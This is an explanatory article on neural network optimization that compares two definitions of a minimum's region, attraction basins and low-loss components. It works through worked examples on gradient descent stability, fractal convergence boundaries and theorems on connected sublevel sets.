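# Basins of attraction and low-loss regions: two definitions of a neural network minimum

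## Two definitions of a minimum

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that sorts photographs takes pixel values as input and returns a score for each category, and these scores depend on the weights. Training is the search for weights that give good scores on a set of examples. It relies on the loss, a single number that measures error and is near zero if the network fits the examples well and larger if it fits them badly. For a given set of examples, the loss depends only on the weights.

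Researchers usually picture the loss geometrically. A network with N weights is a point θ in an N-dimensional parameter space, with one axis per weight, and the loss L(θ) is the height above that point. The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the slopes along all the axes and points in the direction of steepest increase. Points where the gradient is zero are called stationary points. A stationary point is a local minimum if no nearby point has lower loss, and a saddle if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

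The optimizer is the algorithm that updates the weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, repeats the step θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), is its limit as the steps become infinitely small. Most people train with noisy variants of gradient descent, which estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. These variants often add momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. All of these methods start from initial weights that practitioners draw at random, typically from a Gaussian or uniform distribution.

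Much of the research on why trained networks do well on new data compares minima by size. But a local minimum in the strict sense is often a single point, which has no size. The comparison therefore needs a region around each minimum, and the two main candidates are the attraction basin and the low-loss component.

### The attraction basin

The attraction basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which a stated optimizer ends there. To write this down, treat one training step as a map T from the current weights to the next ones, and let Tᵏ stand for k steps in a row. The attraction basin of a minimum θ* is then

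B(θ*) = { θ₀ : Tᵏ(θ₀) → θ* as k → ∞ }.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, use this definition with the gradient descent step as T. The definition extends to a set of minima by requiring convergence to the set instead of to θ*. This version is often necessary for large networks because their minima can form continuous curves or surfaces, and the attraction basin of a single point on such a surface may have zero volume.

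*First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) discusses a two-variable example with the loss L = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y². It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle at (0, 0). Under gradient flow, x shrinks to zero while y moves to 1 if it starts positive and to −1 if it starts negative, so the minima's basins of attraction are the upper and lower half-planes. Starting points on the x-axis flow to the saddle, but a line has no area, so a random starting point has zero probability of lying on it. Lee and colleagues proved a general version of this for strict saddles, which have at least one direction of downward curvature. If the curvature of the loss has an upper bound and the step size is below the reciprocal of that bound, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle has zero volume.

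A finite step size changes T but not the loss, and the half-planes no longer predict where gradient descent ends up. For η = 0.1, gradient descent takes y to 1.1y − 0.1y³. Starting from y = 4, it jumps to −2 on the first step and then settles at −1, the minimum on the other side. Starting from y = 5, it jumps to −7 and diverges.

Liang and Montúfar study the loss ½(u·v − c)², where u and v are vectors of weights and c is a target number. For almost any starting point, they derive the largest step size that still allows convergence. For a fixed step size, the starting points that converge fill a bounded region, which shrinks as the step size grows. Near the edge of this region, the endpoint is unpredictable. Any ball around an edge point, however small, contains starting points that lead to global minima of arbitrarily large norm and, if c is not zero, a starting point that leads to a saddle.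 At smaller step sizes, the dynamics are stable.

A basin of attraction requires only a map that can be applied repeatedly, not a loss. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (Beise and Dias Da Cruz, 2020) studies basins in a network's input space, where the map is the trained network, applied repeatedly to its own output. Results about those basins do not carry over to parameter space.

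With random batches, two runs from the same initial weights can end at different minima, so each starting point θ₀ has a probability q(θ₀) of leading to a given set of minima, instead of being simply inside or outside the basin. Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, treat this case for dynamical systems in general. Because persistent noise can carry a run out of a region it has reached, they fix a time scale and use the probability that the run is inside the target set when it stops. The size of the noisy basin is the average of q over the distribution of starting points, which equals the ordinary basin size if q is always 0 or 1.

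Lindner and Hellmann also point out that one can estimate this size without knowing the basin's shape, by repeatedly drawing a random starting point, running the system and noting where it ends. If the basin's true share of starting points is b, the standard error after n runs is √(b(1 − b)/n), whatever the number of dimensions. For a share of 0.7, the standard error after 100 runs is about 0.05. The method doesn't work for very small basins, because no feasible number of runs would hit them even once.

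### The low-loss component

The low-loss component involves no optimizer. Choose a tolerance ε > 0 and collect all the points whose loss is at most L(θ*) + ε. This collection is a sublevel set, and it may consist of several separate pieces. The low-loss component is the piece around the minimum:

C(θ*, ε) = the connected piece of { θ : L(θ) ≤ L(θ*) + ε } that contains θ*.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) calls a set connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous curve inside the set. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues define the component almost the same way, but with a strict inequality. They offer this definition as an interpretation of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 term "flat minimum", and use the component's volume as one measure of flatness.

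The low-loss component does not depend on the step size or on whether the network is trained. It does depend on the threshold ε, and the loss does not determine which value to choose. Both the low-loss component and the basin of attraction depend on the loss, and therefore on the training examples.

The two kinds of region also divide parameter space differently. Without noise, every starting point that converges belongs to exactly one basin of attraction, so basins never overlap. Low-loss components usually leave most of the space uncovered, and at a high enough threshold one component can contain many minima, so it can't be assigned to a single one.

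Measuring the size of either region requires a measure, a rule that assigns a volume to each region. One common choice is the uniform measure, which gives ordinary length, area or volume. The other is the distribution of initial weights, under which a region's volume is the probability that a freshly initialized network falls inside it. For an attraction basin, this is the probability that training ends at the minimum in question. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, use the same relation between volume and probability in physics, with uniformly distributed starting points and steepest descent. For a low-loss component, the volume is the probability that random initial weights lie in that component, and so already have low loss, before any training.

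The uniform measure can give a low-loss component infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the second layer's by α leaves the network's output unchanged. A small box of low-loss points around a minimum therefore has stretched copies elsewhere with the same losses, all connected to it. If the layers have different numbers of weights, a suitable α makes the copy's volume arbitrarily large; if the numbers are equal, there are infinitely many disjoint copies of equal volume. Either way, for every ε, the component around any minimum with nonzero weights in both layers has infinite volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose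 (2025) avoid infinite volumes by using the distribution of initial weights, whose total probability is 1.

The literature uses "basin" in several ways. In a footnote, Scherlis and Belrose reserve the word for the whole region that flows towards a low-loss region, but they also quote earlier work that used it for the points near a minimizer with loss below a cutoff. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) defines a basin as a closed convex region on which all sublevel sets are connected and every local minimum is global. Some authors measure hybrids, such as the set of low-loss points connected to the trained network by a straight line of low loss. From here on, "attraction basin" and "low-loss component" have only the meanings given above.

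### Two wells on a line

Ranking minima by one region can give the opposite order to ranking them by the other, even in a network with a single weight. Suppose the weight ranges from 0 to 10 and the loss has two wells.

Well A has its minimum at 3.5, with loss 0. The loss rises linearly to 0.9 within a distance of 0.1 on either side, and then much more slowly, again linearly, to 1 at a distance of 3.5. The well is a narrow shaft in the middle of a wide, almost level plain. Well B has its minimum at 8.5, also with loss 0, and the loss rises linearly to 1 at a distance of 1.5. The wells meet at 7, where the loss is 1. (The corners in this loss are for ease of calculation, and rounding them off slightly would change little.)

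Under gradient flow every start between 0 and 7 slides to 3.5 and every start between 7 and 10 slides to 8.5. The attraction basins have lengths 7 and 3. The lengths of the low-loss components depend on the threshold:

| Region | Well A | Well B |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction basin, gradient flow | 7 | 3 |
| Low-loss component, threshold 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Low-loss component, threshold 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
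| Low-loss component, threshold 0.95 | 3.6 | 2.85 |
| Sublevel set, threshold 1 | one piece of length 10 | the same piece |

A's basin of attraction is more than twice as large as B's, but at a loss threshold of 0.5, B's low-loss region is 13.5 times as large as A's. A's region becomes the larger one again at a threshold of about 0.94, where the plain around the shaft starts to count as low-loss. At threshold 1 the two components merge, so neither well has a separate length.

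Both sets of lengths are correct, but they give probabilities for different procedures. Gradient flow from a starting point chosen uniformly at random ends in A 70% of the time. Picking points uniformly at random, with no training, until one has loss 0.5 or less gives a point in B about 93% of the time.

The 70% figure also depends on running gradient flow without a time limit. The slope on the plain is only about 0.03, so the flow needs about 116 units of time to cross it from the far edge, while the longest descent into B takes 2.25 units. If the flow stops after 10 units, only the starts within about 0.39 of A's minimum have arrived. They span a length of 0.79, which is now well below B's 3. An attraction basin describes where training ends up in the limit, so real runs that stop early can produce quite different shares.

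### When one region contains the other

If the low-loss component of θ* is bounded and θ* is its only stationary point, then under gradient flow the whole component lies inside the basin of attraction of θ*.

Along gradient flow the loss changes at the rate dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², which is never positive. A path that starts in the component therefore stays at or below the threshold, and because the path is continuous, it cannot move to another component of the sublevel set. The component is closed and bounded, so the path must accumulate somewhere inside it. The loss cannot keep falling at a fixed rate forever, so the path can accumulate only at stationary points, and θ* is the only one in the component.

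Both conditions matter. In an unbounded component, a path could drift to infinity with its loss still falling, and the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found show that unbounded components are normal for the kind of network they studied. If the component contained a saddle or a second minimum, some paths could end there. The argument also works for minima that form a surface, with the surface in place of θ*, provided the component is bounded and has no other stationary points. Finite steps need a separate check because a large step can leave the component. Looser statements about minima and stability are easy to get wrong. *From Combinatorics to Geometry* (2023) notes that standard references contain mistakes on this subject, and that some implications hold for analytic functions but fail for functions that are only smooth.

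A low-loss region around a minimum can lie inside that minimum's basin of attraction without filling it. In the two-variable example of Lee and colleagues, the minima have loss −¼ and the saddle has loss 0. At a threshold just below 0, the low-loss set has two bounded components, one around each minimum, each with an area close to 4/3. Each basin is a half-plane, with infinite area. Above 0, the components join across the x-axis, and the merged region is not contained in either basin.

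Power grid engineers use the same geometry to determine which disturbances a generator will recover from. They replace the loss with an energy function that falls along the system's motion. As *Robustness of the Closest Unstable Equilibrium Point Along a P-V Curve* (2018) explains, the point of lowest energy on the edge of the attraction basin sets the largest energy level whose region fits entirely inside the basin. The share of the basin that such a region covers varies. In *Learn Locally, Extend Globally*, Netto, Kale and colleagues (2026) used functions learned from data to certify regions of this type for a two-variable model of one generator, and covered at most 66% of the basin. A low-loss component can therefore give a lower bound on an attraction basin, but not an upper bound by itself.

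This matters for a well-known explanation of why networks generalize, i.e., do well on examples outside the training set. The volume hypothesis, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) states it, is that minima that generalize well fill much more of parameter space than other minima, so almost any procedure that lowers the loss is likely to find one. Wu, Zhu and E (2017) made an early version of this argument in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*. They defined basins by gradient flow and proposed that random initial weights nearly always fall in the basins of good minima. They could not measure those basins directly, so they estimated their size from the curvature of the loss at the minimum, reasoning that a large basin often goes with a flat valley. Well A is a counterexample, since it has the steeper bottom and the larger basin. Wu and colleagues called the estimate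 rough and asked for a less local quantity.

Two questions remain open. The first is whether trained networks sit in separate minima at all. In the example, every path from A to B must reach a loss of 1, which is a loss barrier. If a low-loss path joined A and B, they would belong to the same low-loss component, even if gradient flow still took different starting points to different endpoints. The second question is what it means to say that one solution has, for instance, a thousand times the volume of another. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) ends by asking for the "correct definition" of volume in a space where rescaling the weights can leave the network unchanged, and for a way to identify the attraction basins of good minima. The ratio of two attraction volumes tells us how much more often training reaches one solution than the other, for a particular optimizer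 and distribution of starting points. To predict the same thing from low-loss volumes, we need a further argument that the optimizer reaches low-loss regions in proportion to their size.

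## A two-weight network in which both regions can be calculated

Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity. It multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. If the only training example asks for an output of 1 when the input is 1, the squared-error loss is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) uses this loss as its introductory example. The loss is zero at every point with uv = 1. These minima form the two branches of a hyperbola, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, so none of them is isolated. The only other stationary point is the origin, a saddle with loss ½. From there the loss falls if u and v move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

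### The low-loss region

The sublevel set at threshold ε contains the points with |uv − 1| ≤ √(2ε). For ε = 0.005, this means that uv lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Around the positive branch, the low-loss region is a strip between the curves v = 0.9/u and v = 1.1/u, so its height at u is 0.2/u. The part with u between 1/R and R has area

∫ (0.2/u) du = 0.4 ln R.

That is 0.92 for R = 10 and 2.76 for R = 1000, and it grows without limit as R increases. This happens because the rescaling of weights that Dinh and colleagues described also leaves this network's output unchanged.

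The volume is finite when measured by the distribution of initial weights. If u and v are independent standard Gaussians, a network has a 2.7% chance of starting in one of the two strips, split equally between them by symmetry.

The strips stay separate for every threshold below ½, because any path between the branches must pass through a point where u or v is zero, and the loss at every such point is ½. The loss barrier between the branches is therefore ½, and the two low-loss components merge at that threshold.

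A second hidden unit removes the barrier. The weights u and v are then vectors with two entries, and the output is their inner product u·v. Setting u = v = (cos t, sin t) gives u·v = 1 for every t. As t runs from 0 to π, the weights move from u = v = (1, 0) to u = v = (−1, 0), and the loss does not rise.

The same holds for the whole set of minima. The condition u·v = 1 is equivalent to ‖u + v‖² = 4 + ‖u − v‖², so for each value of u − v, the sum u + v can be any point on a sphere of known radius. If the vectors have one component, this sphere is two points, which give the two branches. With two or more components, the sphere is connected, and so is the set of minima. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetries of this kind to count the connected pieces for linear networks in general.

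### Attraction basins under gradient flow

For the two-weight network, gradient flow follows

du/dt = −(uv − 1)v and dv/dt = −(uv − 1)u.

The rate of change of u² − v² is 2u(du/dt) − 2v(dv/dt) = −2(uv − 1)uv + 2(uv − 1)uv = 0. Each run therefore keeps its starting value of u² − v². *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) contains a similar conservation law for deeper linear networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) extends the idea to the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron in networks with rectified linear units.

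The sum u + v changes at the rate −(uv − 1)(u + v), so it can't change sign. All starting points in the half-plane u + v > 0 flow to the positive branch, and all those in the half-plane u + v < 0 flow to the negative branch. Starting points on the line u + v = 0 flow to the saddle.

The attraction basin of a single minimum is only a curve, which has zero area, because the conserved value u² − v² and the sign of u + v together determine the endpoint. For the minimum (1, 1), the basin is the ray u = v > 0. A run from (3, 1) has u² − v² = 8 and ends at about (2.85, 0.35), as does every other run that starts on the same curve.

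Something similar happens whenever minima form a continuous set, such as a curve or surface. Noise-free attraction basins never overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. No more than n of them can have a probability of 1/n or more, so only countably many can have a probability above zero. Since a curve or surface has uncountably many points, all but at most countably many of the minima have zero attraction volume individually, though it still makes sense to ask for the attraction volume of a set of them.

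*Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) analyses gradient flow near a smooth surface of minima, using the map from each starting point to its endpoint. At a minimum, the derivative of this map is the projection onto directions along the surface. A small move of the start along the surface therefore moves the endpoint by the same amount, while a small move at right angles to the surface has no first-order effect. As a result, the starts that share an endpoint always form a set with fewer dimensions than parameter space.

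This is probably typical of large networks. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar cite a theorem by Cooper that the global minima of wide networks with a smoothed rectified activation form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of training examples.

### Which minima survive a finite step

Write r = uv − 1 for the error. One step of gradient descent multiplies u + v by 1 − ηr and u − v by 1 + ηr. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, derives for any loss that depends only on the product of two weights. For the loss here, it reads

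new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) × (1 − η²r²).

Gradient descent thus conserves u² − v² only approximately. It also does not always preserve the sign of u + v, which flips whenever ηr exceeds 1, i.e., when uv > 1 + 1/η.

From (2, 2), where r = 3, gradient flow moves down the diagonal to (1, 1). One gradient descent step from the same point with η = 0.5 multiplies u + v by −½ and lands exactly on (−1, −1), a minimum on the other branch.

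The step size η also determines which minima can attract nearby points. At a minimum, the loss is flat along the branch and has curvature u² + v² across it. This larger curvature is called the sharpness. In a general network, the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A step multiplies a small displacement across the branch by about 1 − η(u² + v²), so the displacement shrinks if the sharpness is below 2/η and grows if it is above. For η = 0.5, only minima with sharpness below 4 are stable, which leaves the part of each branch where |u| is between 0.52 and 1.93.

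The flattest minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have sharpness 2, so no minimum is stable when the step size η is greater than 1. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove more generally that, for linear networks with squared error, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a minimum has zero volume above some step size.

Liang and Montúfar work out the whole convergence region. For the two-weight loss, almost every starting point converges to a minimum if η is below

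η* = min{ 1, 8 / (s + √(s² − 16(uv − 1))) }, where s = u² + v²,

and fails to converge if η is above it. The proof follows the quantity Q = s + √(s² − 16(uv − 1)) during training. A step never raises Q while it is below 8/η, and never lowers it while it is above 8/η. For vectors, the formula is the same with u·v in place of uv.

If we fix η below 1, the condition Q < 8/η describes an ellipse. For η = 0.5, it simplifies to

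2u² + 2v² − uv < 15,

which has an area of about 24.3. In general the area is 2π√(4 − η²)/η. The table compares this area with the length of the stable part of each branch.

| Step size | Stable minima (positive branch) | Length of stable part | Area that converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | u from 0.22 to 4.47 | 7.2 | 125.5 |
| 0.5 | u from 0.52 to 1.93 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
| 0.9 | u from 0.79 to 1.26 | 0.67 | 12.5 |
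| above 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

As η approaches 1, the stable part of the branch shrinks to a point, but the area of starting points that converge to it falls only to 10.9, then drops to zero. The length of a set of minima is therefore a poor guide to the size of the region it attracts.

The boundary case η = 1 is a possible exception to the zero-volume rule. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) shows that large steps near a surface of minima produce a slow drift along the surface towards lower sharpness. Building on earlier work for losses with a single output, it distinguishes three cases. If η is below 2 divided by the lowest sharpness, runs end at a minimum that is not quite the flattest. If η is slightly above that value, they end up alternating between two points. If η equals it exactly, they converge slowly to the flattest minimum.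 In the two-weight example, this would give (1, 1) a basin with positive area, but only at η = 1.

On the branches, the ellipse contains the minima with sharpness below 4/η, which is 8 for η = 0.5. At this step size, minima with sharpness between 4 and 8 repel nearby points, but almost all of those points still converge elsewhere. For example, the point (2.5, 0.41) is close to the minimum (2.5, 0.4), which has sharpness 6.4. Gradient flow hardly moves from this point, but gradient descent oscillates with growing swings, crosses to the other branch on the seventh step and settles within about 0.002 of (−1, −1). Almost all starts near minima with sharpness above 8 diverge.

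*Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) states that gradient descent cannot converge to a minimum with sharpness above 2/η. But Liang and Montúfar point out that a run can land exactly on such an unstable minimum after finitely many steps. The starting points that lead to this have zero area, so they don't affect volumes.

### One set of minima, four volumes

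The share of the total volume belonging to all minima that belongs to those with sharpness above 4 depends on the region and on the measure. The Gaussian rows below use independent standard Gaussian weights, and the low-loss rows use a thin strip (the limit of small ε).

| What we measure | Share belonging to minima with sharpness above 4 |
|---|---|
| Low-loss region, uniform measure | all but a finite area |
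| Low-loss region, Gaussian measure | 13% |
| Attraction basins, gradient flow, Gaussian starts | 8.5% |
| Attraction basins, gradient descent with η = 0.5, Gaussian starts | 0% |

In the last row, about 97.4% of starts reach flatter minima and the other 2.6% diverge. The loss is the same in all four rows.

The Gaussian percentages for the low-loss region and gradient flow are fairly close, but we could not tell from either one that a step size of 0.5 reduces the share to zero.

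The choice matters much less when comparing the two *branches*. Changing the sign of both weights swaps the branches and leaves the loss and the update rule unchanged, so the branches have equal attraction volumes for every step size under any measure with the same symmetry. Individual starting points do change sides. For η = 0.5, just under 10% of the ellipse crosses the line u + v = 0 on the first step, but this exchange leaves the total volumes unchanged.

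### Near the edge of the convergence region

From (2, 2), the critical step size is 2/3. At that value, gradient descent jumps between (2, 2) and (−2, −2) forever, and at larger values it diverges. Below it, the endpoint switches back and forth between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as the step size increases. A step size of 0.3 leads to (1, 1), 0.5 to (−1, −1), 0.65 to (1, 1), and 0.66 to (−1, −1).

This sensitivity comes from the dynamics on the boundary of the ellipse. Let z = η(uv − 1). Liang and Montúfar show that on the boundary, z stays between −2 and 2 and each step replaces z with z³ − 3z. If we write z = 2 cos φ, the new value is 2 cos 3φ, so each step triples the angle and any small error in it. After ten steps, the error is about 59,000 times as large. Starting points just inside the ellipse behave this way for a while before they settle.

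As the previous section noted, starts near the boundary can reach minima of any norm, but the sharpest of these have zero-volume basins. Liang and Montúfar also prove a version that holds when we ignore sets of zero volume. For any disc around a boundary point, however small, and any range of norms that stable minima can have, a set of starts with positive area inside the disc leads to minima in that range. For η = 0.5, a start near the boundary could lead to a minimum with any sharpness from 2 to 4, and specifying the start more precisely does not narrow this range until the precision is finer than the distance to the boundary.

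This also rules out a simple replacement for u² − v², the conserved quantity we used to draw the basins for gradient flow. Liang and Montúfar prove that for any step size below 1, the only continuous functions of the two weights that gradient descent conserves from every starting point are constants.

The ellipse itself is smooth, however, so it is easy to predict whether almost any start converges. Predicting which minimum it reaches is difficult.

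### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, here (λ/2)(u² + v²). For λ between 0 and 1, it replaces the two branches of minima with two points, u = v = ±√(1 − λ), and the origin remains a saddle.

The penalty makes the low-loss component around each minimum bounded. For λ = 0.1, the component within 0.005 of the lowest loss has an area of about 0.05, and this area grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Gradient flow now leads from every point in each half-plane to a single minimum, so single minima have attraction volume. At thresholds below the saddle's loss, each low-loss component satisfies both conditions of the containment argument in the previous section, so it lies inside its minimum's basin.

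With large steps, weight decay makes the outcome harder to predict. Liang and Montúfar prove that the boundary between starts that converge and starts that don't becomes self-similar, meaning that in suitable coordinates three smaller copies of the boundary cover it. The result holds if λ is at most 1/(2η) and at most 1/η minus the size of the target. Almost every start that converges reaches either the nearest global minimum or the farthest one, and every neighbourhood of certain boundary points contains starts of both kinds.

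For almost all starting points, gradient descent converges if the step size η is less than 8/(4λ + Q), and it reaches the nearest minimum if η is less than 4/(4λ + Q). Starting from (2, 2) with λ = 0.1, these limits are about 0.65 and 0.32.

Liang and Montúfar estimated how rough the boundary is by counting the boxes needed to cover it, for a target of 0.5, λ = 0.2 and η = 1. Using boxes between 1/4 and 1/256 of the picture's width, they obtained a fractal dimension of 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. The self-similarity is a theorem, but the dimension is a numerical estimate for this one setting.

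The boundary's dimension of 1.249 determines how much predictions improve when we know the starting points more precisely. If we know each starting point only to within a distance δ, the share of starts whose outcome we might get wrong scales roughly as δ to the power 2 − 1.249 = 0.751. Knowing the starts 1,000 times more precisely therefore reduces that share by a factor of about 180, compared with 1,000 for a smooth boundary.

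A fractal boundary of this kind still has zero area, so the basins have well-defined volumes, and we can estimate them with Lindner and Hellmann's sampling method. Methods that trace the edge of a basin, or that assume nearby starting points share an endpoint, are more prone to error. Studies of particle systems have found a related problem, in which some optimizers assign starting points to the wrong basins.

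### How much carries over to larger networks

The stability threshold carries over well to other networks. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes 2/η as a universal threshold for gradient descent on the full training set, documented for many architectures, datasets and losses. In the usual pattern, which Gan summarizes and Cohen and colleagues first described in detail, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then oscillates around that value while the loss fluctuates but falls in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists twelve later works that observed the sharpness hovering near the threshold, which needs corrections for momentum and batch size.

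In an experiment in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023), the step size affected which minimum training reached. The networks had one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLU) and learned to classify handwritten digits. With the smaller initial weights tested, the final sharpness was the same, 2/η*, for step sizes up to a critical value η*. Any larger step made that minimum unstable, and training ended at a flatter one. In at least one case, η* was well below the standard step size of 0.1, so the effect can occur at ordinary step sizes.

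Where training ends within the stable set depends on the loss. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) studies a product of four weights whose dynamics reduce to two variables, again with minima on the hyperbola xy = 1. For η = 0.2, training from a whole region of starting points ended at minima with sharpness between 9.9 and 10, just below the threshold 2/η = 10. Gan proves that training also ends just below the threshold for a broad class of losses l(uv), including binary cross-entropy, if η is small and training starts close to a minimum with sharpness slightly above 2/η.

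Gan's theorem requires 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ to be positive at the minimum. The squared error ½(uv − 1)² doesn't meet this condition because the third and fourth derivatives of l are zero. This fits the run from (2.5, 0.41), which ended at a sharpness of about 2 instead of just below 4. The two-weight network correctly shows which minima lose their attraction volume, but it is a poor model of how other losses distribute that volume among the remaining minima.

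The evidence for unpredictable endpoints is more limited. Liang and Montúfar extend their theorems to matrices, but only for starting weights that satisfy certain orthogonality conditions, such as multiples of the identity matrix. In their simulations with general starting matrices, the convergence boundary was not smooth even without weight decay. The smooth ellipse may therefore be specific to the simplest case.

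They also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on 50 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. In one test, with 100 neurons per layer, they started every run from the same weights and varied the step size η. At smaller step sizes, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. At larger ones, it jumped around and took almost every value below 2/η. They saw the same two regimes with cross-entropy loss, although the final sharpness lay below the curve.

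In another test, they fixed the step size at 0.05 and trained networks with 25 neurons per layer from 90,000 starting points on a random two-dimensional slice of parameter space. Maps of the final loss and sharpness showed fractal-looking patterns, in which starting points that led to good solutions, poor solutions and divergence were closely interleaved. The patterns looked similar with and without weight decay, so weight decay does not seem to cause them in these networks.

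These tests suggest that the two-weight network is not an isolated case, but they don't show how much of a realistic starting distribution is affected. The training set was tiny, and the runs on the slice stopped after at most 3,000 steps, so some of the pattern could reflect how quickly the runs trained rather than which minimum they would eventually reach. If the slice passes through the origin, as the description suggests, the starting points also had norms of at least 36, compared with about 10 for a common random initialization of a network this size.

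Liang and Montúfar attribute the chaos to folding, in which gradient descent maps several separate regions onto the same one. They prove that a form of this folding occurs in networks with polynomial activations, for all but finitely many step sizes. The argument for chaos also requires the folded regions to contain the boundary of a basin, which they leave open. The theorem doesn't cover the networks in their experiments, which use ReLU, because ReLU is not a polynomial.

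Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar tested whether training converges, using images of handwritten zeros and ones. Networks with a smooth activation (GELU) and squared error never converged at step sizes above 1. They ran a similar test on ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss and random batches, using 100 starts for each setting to measure how the share of runs that converge depends on the step size. We can find that share by counting successful runs, but measuring how those runs divide among different minima is harder because we first have to decide which trained networks belong to the same set.

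## Theorems on when low-loss regions are connected

Two trained networks lie in the same low-loss component if a low-loss path connects them. Several theorems guarantee such a path between any two solutions of a wide enough network, so in this sense the loss has only one minimum.

### Early results for linear and ReLU networks

*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) proves that every sublevel set of a linear network is connected if each hidden layer is wider than the smaller of the input and output layers. The two-weight network in the previous section fails this condition because it has only one hidden unit. Adding a second unit satisfies the condition, which is consistent with what we found there.

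They also showed that the low-loss regions of ReLU networks can be disconnected. Their counterexample has two hidden units and inputs from two narrow clusters. Two solutions differ only in that the hidden units are swapped. As the clusters shrink, the loss of both solutions approaches zero, but every path between them passes through a point where the two units have parallel incoming weights. The expected loss there is at least ½.

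Their main theorem shows that extra width lowers such barriers. It applies to networks that have n inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, with a limit on the size of each neuron's incoming weights and a penalty on the outgoing ones. Any two such networks with loss below a threshold are connected by a path along which the loss exceeds that threshold by at most order m^(−1/n). The proof uses the fact that some neurons in a wide layer have nearly parallel incoming weights, so one can replace another with little increase in loss. This leaves some neurons unused, and the path builds the other network from them.

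The bound falls very slowly when there are many inputs. Halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many neurons, and a 28 × 28 pixel image has n = 784. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) improves the rate at a fixed threshold to m^(−1/(n−1)) and extends the argument to cross-entropy and similar losses. For a single input, four neurons are enough to remove the barrier. Real barriers may be far smaller than the bound. In Baturin's main test on small problems, none of the 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 hidden neurons had a barrier above 0.00002.

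### Nguyen's theorem

Nguyen proved in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* that the barrier is exactly zero if the network is wide compared with the number of training examples. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth and any loss that is convex in the network's outputs, including squared error and cross-entropy. All training inputs must be distinct.

The activation must not be a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. Every piecewise linear activation except a straight line meets this condition. The width requirement is weaker if the activation is also strictly increasing and takes every real value. ReLU has neither of these properties, but leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero, has both.

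| Activation | Width condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | One hidden layer has at least N neurons, and the layers after it get strictly narrower | No bad local valleys |
| Leaky ReLU | The first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, and the layers from the second onwards get strictly narrower | Every sublevel set is connected and unbounded |
| ReLU | Every hidden layer has at least N neurons | No bad local valleys |
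| ReLU | Every hidden layer has at least 2N neurons | Every sublevel set is connected |

A local valley is a connected component of a sublevel set, the set of points with loss strictly below some threshold. A valley is bad if the loss inside it cannot get arbitrarily close to the lowest value that any outputs could achieve. A bad valley may contain several local minima, or none if the loss keeps falling towards a poor value as the parameters go to infinity. A loss with no bad valleys can still have several separate good ones, but if every sublevel set is connected, there is only one valley at each threshold.

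The proof starts with the case where the training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the weight matrices of the later layers also have full rank, we can choose the first layer to produce any desired outputs on the training set. To connect two networks, Nguyen first moves each one, at constant loss, to a point where the later matrices have full rank. Because the layers get narrower, these matrices are not square, and the full-rank matrices of any non-square shape form a connected set. We can therefore move the later layers of one network until they match those of the other, while adjusting its first layer to keep the outputs fixed.

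The two networks now differ only in their first layers. Nguyen picks a set of outputs with lower loss than either network and moves both networks' outputs towards it in a straight line. Both paths end at the same point, and the loss never rises above its starting value on either path because it is convex in the outputs.

Real training inputs are rarely linearly independent, but a wide layer with at least N neurons can map the N inputs to N linearly independent vectors. These vectors are then the inputs to the rest of the network. The layer's other neurons make it possible to rearrange it until it matches the other network's layer.

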